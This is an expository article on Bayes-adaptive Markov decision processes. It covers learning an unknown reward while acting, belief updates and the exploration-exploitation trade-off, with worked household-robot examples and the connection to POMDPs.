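# Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes and learning an unknown reward while acting

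## Sequential decisions, hidden states and Bayesian belief

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that has to act before it knows how its environment works or what is worth doing. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities and revises it as evidence comes in. It anticipates these revisions when it plans, so it values an action both for the reward it brings and for what the agent would learn from the outcome. The model is now studied mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that learn from the consequences of their actions, but it grew out of 1950s control theory and operations research.

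Suppose a new household robot knows how to wash the dishes and sort the papers on the desk, but doesn't know which chores its owner values. It can't wait until it finds out, because waiting uses up time it could spend on chores. What it learns also depends on what it does, so if it never sorts the papers, it never learns whether the owner likes them sorted. Let θ stand for whatever the robot doesn't know, which here is the owner's true reward function. In other problems, θ also includes the dynamics, or how actions change the world.

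### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions without representing what the agent doesn't know. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. When the probabilities and rewards are known, it need only depend on the current state.

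The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 10. If the problem stops after a fixed number of steps (its horizon), γ can simply be 1. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π, and V*(s) is the highest value any policy can reach from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

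$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

An agent acts optimally by choosing the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and the discounted average of the optimal value V* of the next state. With a finite horizon, one can solve the equation backwards from the last step. With an infinite horizon, a standard method is value iteration, which starts from a guess at V* and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation until the values converge.

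All of this assumes that the agent knows R and P. If it does not know θ, each candidate θ defines a different MDP with its own best policy, and the agent has to choose one policy for all of them. Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling Markov chains with an incompletely known transition law, pointed out that one policy is best under every θ only in trivial cases. "Optimal" therefore needs a further criterion. The minimax criterion judges a policy by its return under the θ where it does worst. Van Hee set this aside because of its odd implications and, like most of the literature, used the Bayes criterion, which gives each θ a prior probability and maximises the average return. A policy that does this is Bayes-optimal. The result depends on the prior, which somebody has to supply.

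### Hidden states and belief

An agent often can't see the state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability Ω(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent has to infer the state from the observations. Its belief, b, is its probability distribution over whatever is hidden, given everything it has observed so far.

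Bayes' rule gives the new belief. For a hidden θ that stays fixed, an agent that takes action a in state s and then observes o moves from b to

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\Pr(o\mid\theta,s,a)\;b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\Pr(o\mid\theta',s,a)\;b(\theta')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be asleep upstairs or out. The bedroom door is shut nine times in ten when the owner is asleep and three times in ten when the owner is out. If the robot finds the door shut, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing the first by their sum gives a probability of 0.75 that the owner is asleep.

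An owner can also come home or wake up, and a belief about a state that moves needs one more step. The agent first works out where the state may have gone, and then weighs in the evidence:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Omega(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Because the agent always knows its own belief, even when it doesn't know the state, a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in their survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, that this brings no computational advantage. The benefit is conceptual, since results and methods for MDPs carry over. A BAMDP similarly combines the belief about θ with the physical state to form a single state, called the hyperstate.

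A belief over a continuous quantity is generally hard to represent and update, but conjugate priors make this easy in some useful cases. A prior is conjugate to a type of observation if the updated belief always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so that learning only changes a few numbers. For example, suppose an owner who finds the desk sorted says thank you with some unknown probability p. The robot can represent its belief about p with a Beta distribution, which has parameters α and β, a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every p is equally likely, and its mean is 1/2. Each thank-you adds 1 to α and each silence adds 1 to β. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a single thank-you gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and a single silence gives Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. However many responses the robot observes, α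 and β summarize everything it has learned about p. The Dirichlet distribution extends this method to outcomes with more than two possible values, such as the next state of an MDP.

### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose the robot now has ten evenings, does one chore each evening, and is rewarded by the number of thank-yous it receives. It knows that washing the dishes earns a thank-you with probability 0.6. It knows nothing about the probability for the desk chore, so its belief about that probability is Beta(1, 1).

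The obvious policy is to act on the best current guess. The expected reward is 0.6 for washing the dishes and 0.5 for sorting the desk, so the robot washes the dishes. It learns nothing about the desk by doing this, so it makes the same choice on all ten evenings, for an expected total reward of 6. It does so even if this owner would have been grateful for a sorted desk nineteen times in twenty.

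Suppose instead that the robot sorts the desk on the first evening, then keeps sorting it if it hears a thank-you and switches permanently to the dishes if it doesn't. The first evening brings 0.5 expected thank-yous. With equal probability, the remaining nine evenings then bring either 2/3 each or 0.6 each, so the expected total is 6.2. Trying the desk gives up 0.1 of an expected thank-you on the first evening, but the robot more than recovers this later because it can use the result to choose its chore.

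Separating a learning phase from an acting phase does worse here than not learning at all. If the robot sorts the desk for five evenings regardless of what it observes and then commits to whichever chore looks better, its expected total is 5.81. By then it is well informed, but it has only five evenings left to use the information, and the fixed schedule has kept it sorting even if nobody wants the desk sorted.

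| Policy over ten evenings | Expected thank-yous |
|---|---|
| Five trial evenings at the desk, then commit | 5.81 |
| Act on the current best guess | 6.00 |
| One trial evening at the desk, then commit | 6.20 |
| Bayes-optimal | 6.37 |

The last figure comes from solving the Bellman equation backwards over the two counts and the number of evenings left. The resulting policy has no separate learning phase. It gives up on the desk if the first evening brings no thank-you. If the first evening brings one and the second doesn't, it tries the desk a third time, even though the mean is back at 1/2 and the dishes look better. The time left also matters, because an untested desk is worth trying only when at least four evenings remain.

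This is the exploration and exploitation problem. The action that looks best now may provide little information, so an agent may have to give up immediate reward to learn more. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, illustrate this with two coins of unknown bias and twenty flips to divide between them, with the goal of getting as many heads as possible. Finding out which coin is better is useful only to the extent that it increases the number of heads, and a good strategy typically mixes flips of the coin that looks better with flips of the other.

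The heuristic of acting on the current means, updating them and repeating is called certainty equivalence. Duff and Barto trace it to a 1965 report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who recognized its flaw. If a very good policy looks bad at first, the heuristic may never produce the evidence that would correct that impression. Control theorists describe the same problem as a failure of identifiability. The controller's own actions can make the system behave the same way under a false parameter as under the true one, and more data from those actions will then not distinguish the two.

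This loss doesn't always occur, though. Van Hee studied a rule closely related to certainty equivalence. It starts with a function that the best action maximizes when θ is known, averages that function over the current belief, and takes the action with the highest average. He proved the rule optimal for long-run average reward under conditions which guarantee that enough information arrives, and for discounted reward in some special models, including a linear system with quadratic costs. In those special models, every step draws from the same unknown distribution whatever the controller does, so no action is more informative than another and exploring has no benefit. The household robot, by contrast, learns about a chore only by doing it.

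### Where the model came from

The idea of planning over one's own information predates the modern sense of "reinforcement learning". In the RAND Corporation paper *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) sorted control problems by how much the controller knows. In some problems it knows exactly what each decision will do, in others it knows only the probabilities, and in a further class, which they called "second-level processes", the probabilities are fixed but unknown. For this last class, they enlarged the state to include both the physical state and an "information pattern" that records what the controller currently believes.

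In their worked example, a controller tries to hold a quantity near zero despite random shocks of size 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 is unknown. They showed that the information pattern reduces to two integers, the number of ones and the number of zeros so far, and remarked that a Beta prior would have analytical advantages. The controller learns without having to explore, because it can work out each shock afterwards whatever it did. Bellman and Kalaba (1959) presented the same approach to engineers later that year in *On adaptive control processes*, and Duff and Barto credit this paper with resolving the exploration problem in principle.

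Researchers considered unknown rewards from the start. In the RAND paper, Bellman and Kalaba noted that, among other gaps in our knowledge, we "may not even know the over-all purpose of the process", but they left that case for later. Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, studied a control problem in which the controller only partly knows the objective. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, treated the two kinds of uncertainty separately. He first worked out when observations of a process with uncertain transition probabilities are worth buying. He then assumed those probabilities were known, put prior distributions on the rewards and updated them by Bayes' rule.

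In Moscow, Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I*, the first of four planned parts. English translations of the first two parts appeared in 1961. The control is "dual" because the same signal both steers the system and probes it, and these two aims can conflict. A driver in an unfamiliar car who brakes a little harder than necessary, to learn how the brakes respond, is doing both. This is the exploration and exploitation problem. Control theory also supplied the mathematics of hidden states. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), by Karl Johan Åström, is one of the papers behind the modern POMDP.

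Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as a 1965 MIT doctoral thesis, brought together the Bayesian treatment of unknown transition probabilities. The enlarged problem has infinitely many states even when the original has finitely many, an obstacle that has shaped the subject since. Van Hee reports that Martin's examples with two states and two actions were already very time-consuming to compute.

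Duff (2002) gave the model its present form in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning: Computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. He took "optimal learning" to mean the behaviour with the highest expected total reward over the agent's entire interaction with an uncertain world, including mistakes made while learning. He kept the full Bayesian model, in which the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and used simulation to look for approximate solutions. Kohar (2023), in *Bayes-Adaptive Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, traces the word "hyperstate" to this thesis, but Duff and Barto had used it some years earlier. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite the thesis when they introduce the BAMDP in their survey. They first assume that the agent knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, and later extend the model to unknown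 rewards.

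## How an unknown reward becomes part of the state

Bellman and Kalaba worked out their enlarged state by hand for one control problem. The same construction works for any MDP with an unknown parameter θ, and needs only a prior over θ and Bayes' rule. It produces another MDP, and the agent can calculate all of that MDP's rewards and transition probabilities from its prior before it acts, even though it doesn't know θ.

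### Building the model

The setup is a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and discount factor. Each θ specifies one MDP in the family, with reward function R_θ and transition probabilities P_θ. The agent's prior over θ is b₀(θ).

A hyperstate is a pair (s, b) of a physical state and a belief. For the household robot, s might be "in the kitchen, chores not started" and b its current belief about what the owner values. If the kitchen looks the same on two evenings but the robot has learned more about the owner's values in between, the hyperstates are different, and the best chore may be different too.

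In hyperstate (s, b), the reward that the agent expects from action a is the average over its belief:

$$\bar R(s,b,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R_\theta(s,a)$$

It averages the transition probabilities in the same way:

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

Statisticians call this second average the posterior predictive distribution. It mixes chance in the world with the agent's ignorance about the world, and for planning the two count alike. (If θ is continuous, the sums become integrals.)

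After acting, the agent sees the next state s′ and the reward r, and Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′. Write this step as b′ = U(b, s, a, r, s′). It involves no chance. The agent can't predict which s′ and r it will see, but it knows in advance what it would believe after each of them. The Bellman equation over hyperstates is therefore

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\bar R(s,b,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',r}\Pr(s',r\mid s,b,a)\,V^*\big(s',\,U(b,s,a,r,s')\big)\Big]$$

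where Pr(s′, r | s, b, a) is again an average over the belief. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints a shorter equation that sums over s′ alone. That is correct when the agent knows the reward function, because r then carries no news. With an unknown reward, r has to be in the sum, since it is what the agent learns from.

The belief b can replace the history because the probability of any future observation depends on the past only through b. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the hyperstate a sufficient statistic, and this property lets the agent use the ordinary Bellman equation. A Bayes-optimal policy looks history-dependent in the original MDP, since the robot does different things in the same kitchen on different evenings, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that the policy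 is Markov in the hyperstate. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) pair the physical state with the full history instead of the belief, which is equivalent because the history and the prior determine the belief.

When θ covers both rewards and dynamics, the next state may be evidence about the reward. If owners who are away tend to leave the kitchen locked, a robot that finds it locked should expect fewer thank-yous before it has done any chore. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) therefore has the agent update on s′, use this intermediate belief to predict r, and then update on r. Lidayan and colleagues instead take the expected reward under the belief held before the step, while *VariBAD* (2019), a method for training agents on many related tasks, takes it under the belief held after the transition. A policy's expected return is the same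 under all these conventions, because an updated expectation, averaged over what the agent might see, equals the original expectation.

### Counting transitions

For unknown dynamics with finitely many states, the belief can be a table of counts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give each state and action a Dirichlet distribution with one count φ for each possible next state. The predictive probability of s′ is its share of the total,

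$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\phi,a)=\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}$$

and the belief update adds 1 to the count of the state that came up. Suppose the robot carries a tray down the hall, and that it may arrive, get stuck on the rug or drop the tray. With counts of 2, 1 and 1, it gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it then gets stuck, the counts become 2, 2 and 1, and the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

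The counts make learning trivial to compute, but using them requires assuming that the distributions for different states and actions are independent. The robot therefore learns nothing about the bedroom rug from getting stuck on the hall rug. The number of hyperstates also still grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Beliefs about rewards

Most work on Bayesian reinforcement learning treats only the dynamics as unknown. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that researchers regard unknown dynamics as the more interesting case, since designers often find dynamics hard to specify in advance but set the reward function themselves. To cover an unknown reward, one adds a belief about it to the hyperstate and must then choose a family of distributions for that belief.

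If each reward is 0 or 1, the agent can use the Beta distribution from the thank-you example, with a separate pair of counts for each state and action. If the reward takes one of several fixed values, such as a rating from one to five stars, a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of those values works the same way.

For a reward on a continuous scale, the standard choice is a Gaussian. Suppose that each observed reward r equals an unknown mean plus noise of known variance σ², and that the agent's belief about the mean is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. After one observation the belief is still Gaussian, with

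$$\frac{1}{v'}=\frac{1}{v}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\qquad m'=v'\Big(\frac{m}{v}+\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the observation, with more weight on whichever is more precise. If the robot expects a chore to be worth 5, with prior and noise variances of 4 each, and then observes 9, its new mean is 7 and its new variance is 2. The variance shrinks by the same amount whatever the robot observes, so the robot can calculate its new variance before the observation, but not its new mean.

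The noise may be unknown as well. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that a uniform prior on its standard deviation can let the posterior converge to zero, which would leave the agent certain of a reward it had barely sampled. They recommend a prior that peaks at a chosen positive value. The posterior they then print for the mean reward needs a correction, however. It is centred on the average of the n observed rewards and leaves out the prior mean μ₀. Under the prior they specify, μ₀ counts as one extra observation, so the centre should be

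$$\frac{\mu_0+n\hat\mu}{n+1}$$

where μ̂ is the observed average. The difference fades as n grows, but after a single observation the prior mean should still have half the weight.

All of these beliefs represent, or can represent, the reward for each state-action pair separately. The method of You and Kurniawati instead models the reward as a weighted sum of features learned by a neural network, and maintains an exact Bayesian belief about the weights and the noise. An observation in one state then changes the predictions for every state with similar features.

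With a finite list of candidate reward functions, observing the reward in one state can also change the agent's beliefs about rewards in other states. The belief assigns a probability to each candidate, and Bayes' rule updates those probabilities. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar has hatched on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. The caterpillar can eat the weed for a certain reward of 21, or lose 5 in reward by crawling to the bush. Its first bite of the bush reveals which of the two candidates is true, and after that nothing in the problem is random. The BAMDP represents the caterpillar's uncertainty before that bite as a random transition, with a probability of 0.1 of reaching the hyperstate where the bush is known to be good.

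Multiplying a known reward function by ten leaves its optimal policy unchanged, but multiplying one of several candidate reward functions by ten can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that its owner values clean dishes at 1 and a sorted desk at 0, and 20% sure of the reverse. The expected rewards are 0.8 for the dishes and 0.2 for the desk. If the designer had written 10 instead of 1 in the second candidate, the expected reward for the desk would be 2, and the robot would prefer to sort the desk. The prior must therefore specify how much is at stake under each hypothesis as well as how likely it is.

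In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir discuss how to choose a prior over each state's reward from general knowledge of the task. They suggest a uniform distribution between fixed limits if the designer knows nothing more, and a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero if most states hardly matter. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. Their formula is equivalent to Beta(1/2, 1/2), which makes high rewards as common as low ones. An uneven choice such as Beta(0.1, 0.9), whose mean is a tenth of the maximum, would better suit problems where only a few states are valuable. For adventure games, they use a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, on the grounds that whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

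### Why exploring becomes ordinary planning

The BAMDP replaces one fixed but unknown θ with a series of gambles, each made at the odds of the current belief. This could in principle distort the problem, since the agent really faces a single θ throughout. Lidayan and colleagues state the result that rules this out. For any policy π that chooses actions from hyperstates,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\bar R(s_t,b_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\;\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

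The left side is the policy's expected return in the BAMDP, and the right side is its return while learning in a real MDP, averaged over MDPs drawn from the prior.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Let L_t(θ) be the probability, if θ is true, of everything the agent has observed up to time t given its actions, and let Z_t be the average of L_t(θ) over the prior. By Bayes' rule, the belief at time t is b₀(θ)L_t(θ)/Z_t. Averaging the probability of the next observation over this belief gives Z_{t+1}/Z_t. The BAMDP multiplies such ratios together to get the probability of a whole history, and in the product

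$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_T}{Z_{T-1}}$$

everything cancels except Z_T, because Z₀ is 1. But Z_T is exactly the probability of that history if nature draws θ once from the prior and keeps it. The two processes produce the same histories equally often. After any given history, the average of R_θ over the θ that might have produced it is the expected reward under the belief, so the returns match as well.

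As a check, under a flat prior, the BAMDP gives two thank-yous in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If p is instead drawn once from that prior and kept fixed, the probability is the average of p² over all values between 0 and 1, which is also 1/3.

An optimal policy for the BAMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal for the original problem, and finding one requires no special theory of exploration. An informative action changes the agent's belief, which is part of the next state, so the Bellman equation already accounts for the value of the information. The agent gives up immediate reward to learn when it expects to gain enough reward later to make up for the loss. It needs no curiosity bonus, and it has no reason to gather information that could never change its actions.

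### A safe action and an untried one

The robot chooses between the dishes, which earn a thank-you with probability 0.6, and the desk, which earns one with an unknown probability p that has a flat prior. This problem is small enough to solve completely. There is no discounting, and the physical state never changes, so a hyperstate consists of the two counts and the number of evenings left.

With one evening left, the robot can't use anything it learns, so it picks the chore with the higher mean. For earlier evenings, the value of sorting the desk is its mean plus the average value of the two hyperstates that might follow. The tree below shows the solution for four evenings. Each figure is the expected number of thank-yous from that point to the end if the robot does that chore tonight and chooses optimally afterwards. Branches stop where the dishes are strictly better.

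```
4 evenings left, Beta(1,1):  desk 2.433   dishes 2.400
├─ thanks (1/2):   3 left, Beta(2,1):  desk 2.067   dishes 1.967
│  ├─ thanks (2/3):   2 left, Beta(3,1):  desk 1.500   dishes 1.350
│  │  ├─ thanks (3/4):   1 left, Beta(4,1):  desk 0.800   dishes 0.600
│  │  └─ silence (1/4):  1 left, Beta(3,2):  desk 0.600   dishes 0.600
│  └─ silence (1/3):  2 left, Beta(2,2):  desk 1.100   dishes 1.200
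└─ silence (1/2):  3 left, Beta(1,2):  desk 1.533   dishes 1.800
```

The calculation runs from the right. After two thank-yous, with two evenings left, the desk is worth 3/4 tonight, followed by 0.8 with probability 3/4 or 0.6 with probability 1/4, which makes 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 1.5. After one thank-you and one silence, the desk has a mean of 1/2, and neither response would lift the last evening above 0.6, so it is worth 1.1 against 1.2 for two evenings of dishes. One step earlier, after a single thank-you, the desk is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. After a first silence, the robot does best to wash the dishes on all three remaining evenings, for 1.8. On the first evening, then,

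$$0.5+\tfrac12(2.067)+\tfrac12(1.800)=2.433$$

which beats the 2.400 from four evenings of dishes.

With only three evenings, if the desk earns a thank-you on the first, choosing it again is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367 over the remaining two. If the desk earns silence, the remaining two evenings go to the dishes, worth 1.2. Choosing the desk first is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.683 + 0.6 = 1.783, just short of the 1.800 from doing the dishes every evening. Trying the desk gives up 0.1 of an expected thank-you on the first evening whether there are three evenings or four, but the fourth adds enough opportunity to use a good result to make up for that loss.

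Once the robot switches to the dishes, it stays with them, because washing dishes doesn't change its belief and leaves less time to benefit from a discovery. If it is thanked for sorting the desk, it sorts the desk again. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* calls these the "stopping-rule" and the "stay-on-a-winner" rule, and shows that both still hold when every change of action is penalized.

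The return-equivalence result offers a separate check on the 2.433. Fix the owner's true p and follow the policy in the tree, choosing the desk at the tie. The expected number of thank-yous works out as

$$J(p)=1.8+0.4p-0.2p^2+2p^3$$

Averaged over all p from 0 to 1, this is 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.067 + 0.5 = 2.433, as expected. J(p) exceeds 2.4, the value of never touching the desk, only when p is above 0.6, so the robot would have done better to leave the desk alone for 60% of the owners that the prior allows. The difference ranges from a loss of 0.6 of a thank-you, with an owner who never wants the desk sorted, to a gain of 1.6, with one who always does.

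### When no evidence about the reward can arrive

Suppose now that the robot knows the dynamics but gets no evidence about the reward at all. The owner never reacts to anything, and the robot doesn't see the rewards it earns. Whatever it observes is then equally probable under every θ. These equal factors cancel in Bayes' rule, so the belief stays at b₀ for ever. The expected reward depends only on the physical state and the action:

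$$\bar R(s,a)=\sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\,R_\theta(s,a)$$

When b is constant, the Bellman equation over hyperstates becomes the ordinary one for an MDP whose known reward function is the mean, R̄. The agent should maximise expected return under R̄ and can ignore its uncertainty about the reward.

Summing over whole trajectories gives a second proof, which makes the conditions easier to see:

$$\sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

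We can swap the order of the two averages because the policy produces the same distribution of trajectories whichever θ is true. If the agent received evidence about θ, it would behave differently under different θ, and the swap would be invalid. For an infinite sum, the swap also needs a technical condition. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that the swap is valid when rewards are bounded and either the discount factor is below 1 or all rewards are zero after some final time.

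Ramachandran and Amir reached the result through linear algebra. For a fixed policy and known dynamics, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards of all states. The weights don't depend on the rewards, so the expected value is the same weighted sum of the expected rewards. They conclude that the optimal policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss compared with knowing the true reward, and they claim this holds whichever p-norm is used to combine the losses at different starting states. Their argument proves it only for a single starting state or for the sum of the losses. A measure such as the largest loss also depends on whether losses at different states tend to occur together, which can't be determined from the mean rewards. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this problem by defining the loss as the expected shortfall in return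 from a given distribution of starting states.

When the dynamics are also unknown, the result still holds if the prior treats rewards and dynamics as independent. The agent then keeps the same mean reward function while it learns the dynamics. If rewards and dynamics are linked, as with the locked kitchen, transitions are evidence about the reward, so the agent's belief about the reward changes as it observes them.

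With ten evenings and an owner who never responds, the robot therefore washes the dishes every time and expects 6 good evenings, compared with 6.37 if the owner responds. No policy can make up the difference without those responses. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a case in which the agent knows the dynamics and can do nothing irreversible, yet no behaviour would let it learn which of two reward hypotheses is correct.

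The collapse also means that uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make an agent careful. Suppose the robot finds a pile of old papers. It is 90% sure that throwing them out is worth 1, and 10% sure that they matter to the owner and that throwing them out is worth −5. The mean is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it throws them out, just as it would if it were certain the value was 0.4. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) infers a distribution over reward functions from the one a designer wrote down. Planning for the expected reward would discard the uncertainty in that distribution, so its agent instead plans for bad cases among the plausible rewards, which makes it cautious but gives up the Bayes criterion.

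Evidence can have a similar effect without any change of criterion, even if the agent does nothing to obtain it. Suppose the owner will say tomorrow whether the papers matter, whatever the robot does. Throwing them out tonight is still worth 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the robot can throw them out tomorrow if they are rubbish and keep them if they aren't. A planner that used only the mean reward function would throw them out tonight.

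## The same problem as planning with a hidden state

An agent that doesn't know θ is in the same position as an agent that can't see part of the state. If θ counts as part of the state, a BAMDP is the belief MDP of a POMDP whose hidden part never changes. Results about POMDPs then apply to learning an unknown reward, including some showing that the best policy is hard to compute.

### Translating in both directions

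A learning problem can be written as a POMDP whose full state is the pair (s, θ). When the agent takes action a, s moves according to P_θ(s′ | s, a) and θ stays fixed. The agent earns R_θ(s, a) and observes s′ and the reward r. Its initial belief consists of the known starting state and the prior b₀(θ).

The belief in a POMDP is normally a distribution over the whole state. Here the agent can see s, so only θ is uncertain. The belief therefore reduces to the hyperstate (s, b). The expected rewards, observation probabilities and belief updates are the same as in the BAMDP, so the two Bellman equations are identical.

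In the POMDP definition given earlier, an observation depends on the action and the state it leads to, but the reward r depends on the state the agent has just left. Adding the latest reward to the visible state fixes this mismatch. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) treats the reward signal as a state variable in this way.

Conversely, if a POMDP's state has a visible part s and a hidden part θ that never changes, fixing θ leaves an ordinary MDP. The POMDP is therefore a family of MDPs with a prior over them, and its belief MDP is the BAMDP for that family. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes its "hidden-goal MDP" as a family of this kind. There is one MDP for each goal a person might have, all with the same states, and the assistant can't see which one it is in.

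Game theorists use the same construction when players don't know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi's method adds an opening chance move that draws the unknown facts from a prior. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates this with adding an unknown parameter to the state of an MDP.

### What a constant θ makes easier

Because θ never changes, the agent needs only the simpler of the two belief updates given earlier. *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses this simplification to plan laboratory tests, during which the hidden facts stay the same.

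Because p is fixed, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the belief about it. Ten evenings at the desk can produce 1,024 sequences of thank-yous and silences, but only 11 different beliefs, one for each number of thank-yous. This is why two counts were enough in the household example. A hypothesis about p that the evidence rules out also stays ruled out, whereas the owner's location can change, so an owner who was certainly out an hour ago may be home now.

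The agent also saves computation by keeping a belief only about the hidden part of the state. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) planned how to manage a threatened population of Gouldian finches in Australia, where four experts had supplied different models of how the birds would respond to each action. On a version with 81 visible states and two candidate models, a standard exact POMDP algorithm took 703.7 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while a variant that kept a belief only about the hidden model took 0.59 seconds. The saving was much smaller with two visible states and four models, where planning five steps ahead took 349.2 seconds with the standard algorithm and 106.8 seconds with the variant.

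### Value functions made of straight lines

POMDP theory also describes the shape of the value function. Suppose there are finitely many θ and a finite horizon. A plan consists of a first action and, for each thing the agent might observe next, a further plan. If θ were known, the plan would have some expected return α(θ). Since the agent has only a belief, the plan is worth

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha(\theta)$$

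which is linear in b. The list of numbers α(θ) is the plan's α-vector. The optimal value at each belief is the value of the best plan there, so its graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, or of flat surfaces if there are more than two hypotheses.

In the example of the old papers, throwing out the pile is worth 1 if the papers are rubbish and −5 if they matter to the owner. With two hypotheses, one number describes the belief, so let b be the probability that the papers matter. The robot has two evenings and can run a test by leaving one sheet on the kitchen table, with a reward of −0.1 for the time taken. The owner takes the sheet back with probability 0.8 if the papers matter and 0.2 if they don't.

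| Plan | If rubbish | If they matter | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 1 | −5 | 1 − 6b |
| Test, then throw them out unless the owner takes the sheet | 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.7 − 1.8b |
| Keep the papers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.7 is an 80% chance of gaining 1 by throwing out rubbish, minus 0.1 for the test, and the −1.1 is a 20% chance of losing 5, minus the same 0.1. Every other plan does worse than one of these three at every belief. Throwing the papers out at once is best when b is below 1/14, testing is best from there up to 7/18, and keeping them is best above that. At the earlier belief of b = 0.1, testing is worth 0.52, compared with 0.40 for throwing them out.

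The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays straight. This is why free information can't lower the agent's expected return. At b = 0.1, the robot's belief after the test will be either 4/13, with probability 0.26, or 1/37, with probability 0.74. These average to 0.1, as they must. With one evening left, the robot's optimal value is 0 at the first belief and 0.838 at the second, which average to 0.62. Without the test, the optimal value would be 0.40. The value of information is therefore 0.22, more than twice what the test costs.

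If both possible new beliefs fall on the same straight piece of the value function, the information has no value. For example, at b = 0.5 the robot would keep the papers whatever happened to the sheet. Convexity also gives an upper limit, because the value function can't rise above the line joining its two ends. Here that line is 1 − b, the return of a robot that knows the truth. At b = 0.1 the limit is 0.9, the same value found earlier for waiting when the owner will settle the question tomorrow.

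One can build the α-vectors backwards from the last step. If the plan takes action a in state s and then follows the plan with α-vector α_{s′} on reaching s′, its own α-vector is

$$\alpha(\theta)=R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha_{s'}(\theta)$$

If the agent observes more than s′, the sum also runs over the other observations. Each θ appears separately on both sides of the equation. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can change, so the same calculation has to combine the entries for different hidden states.

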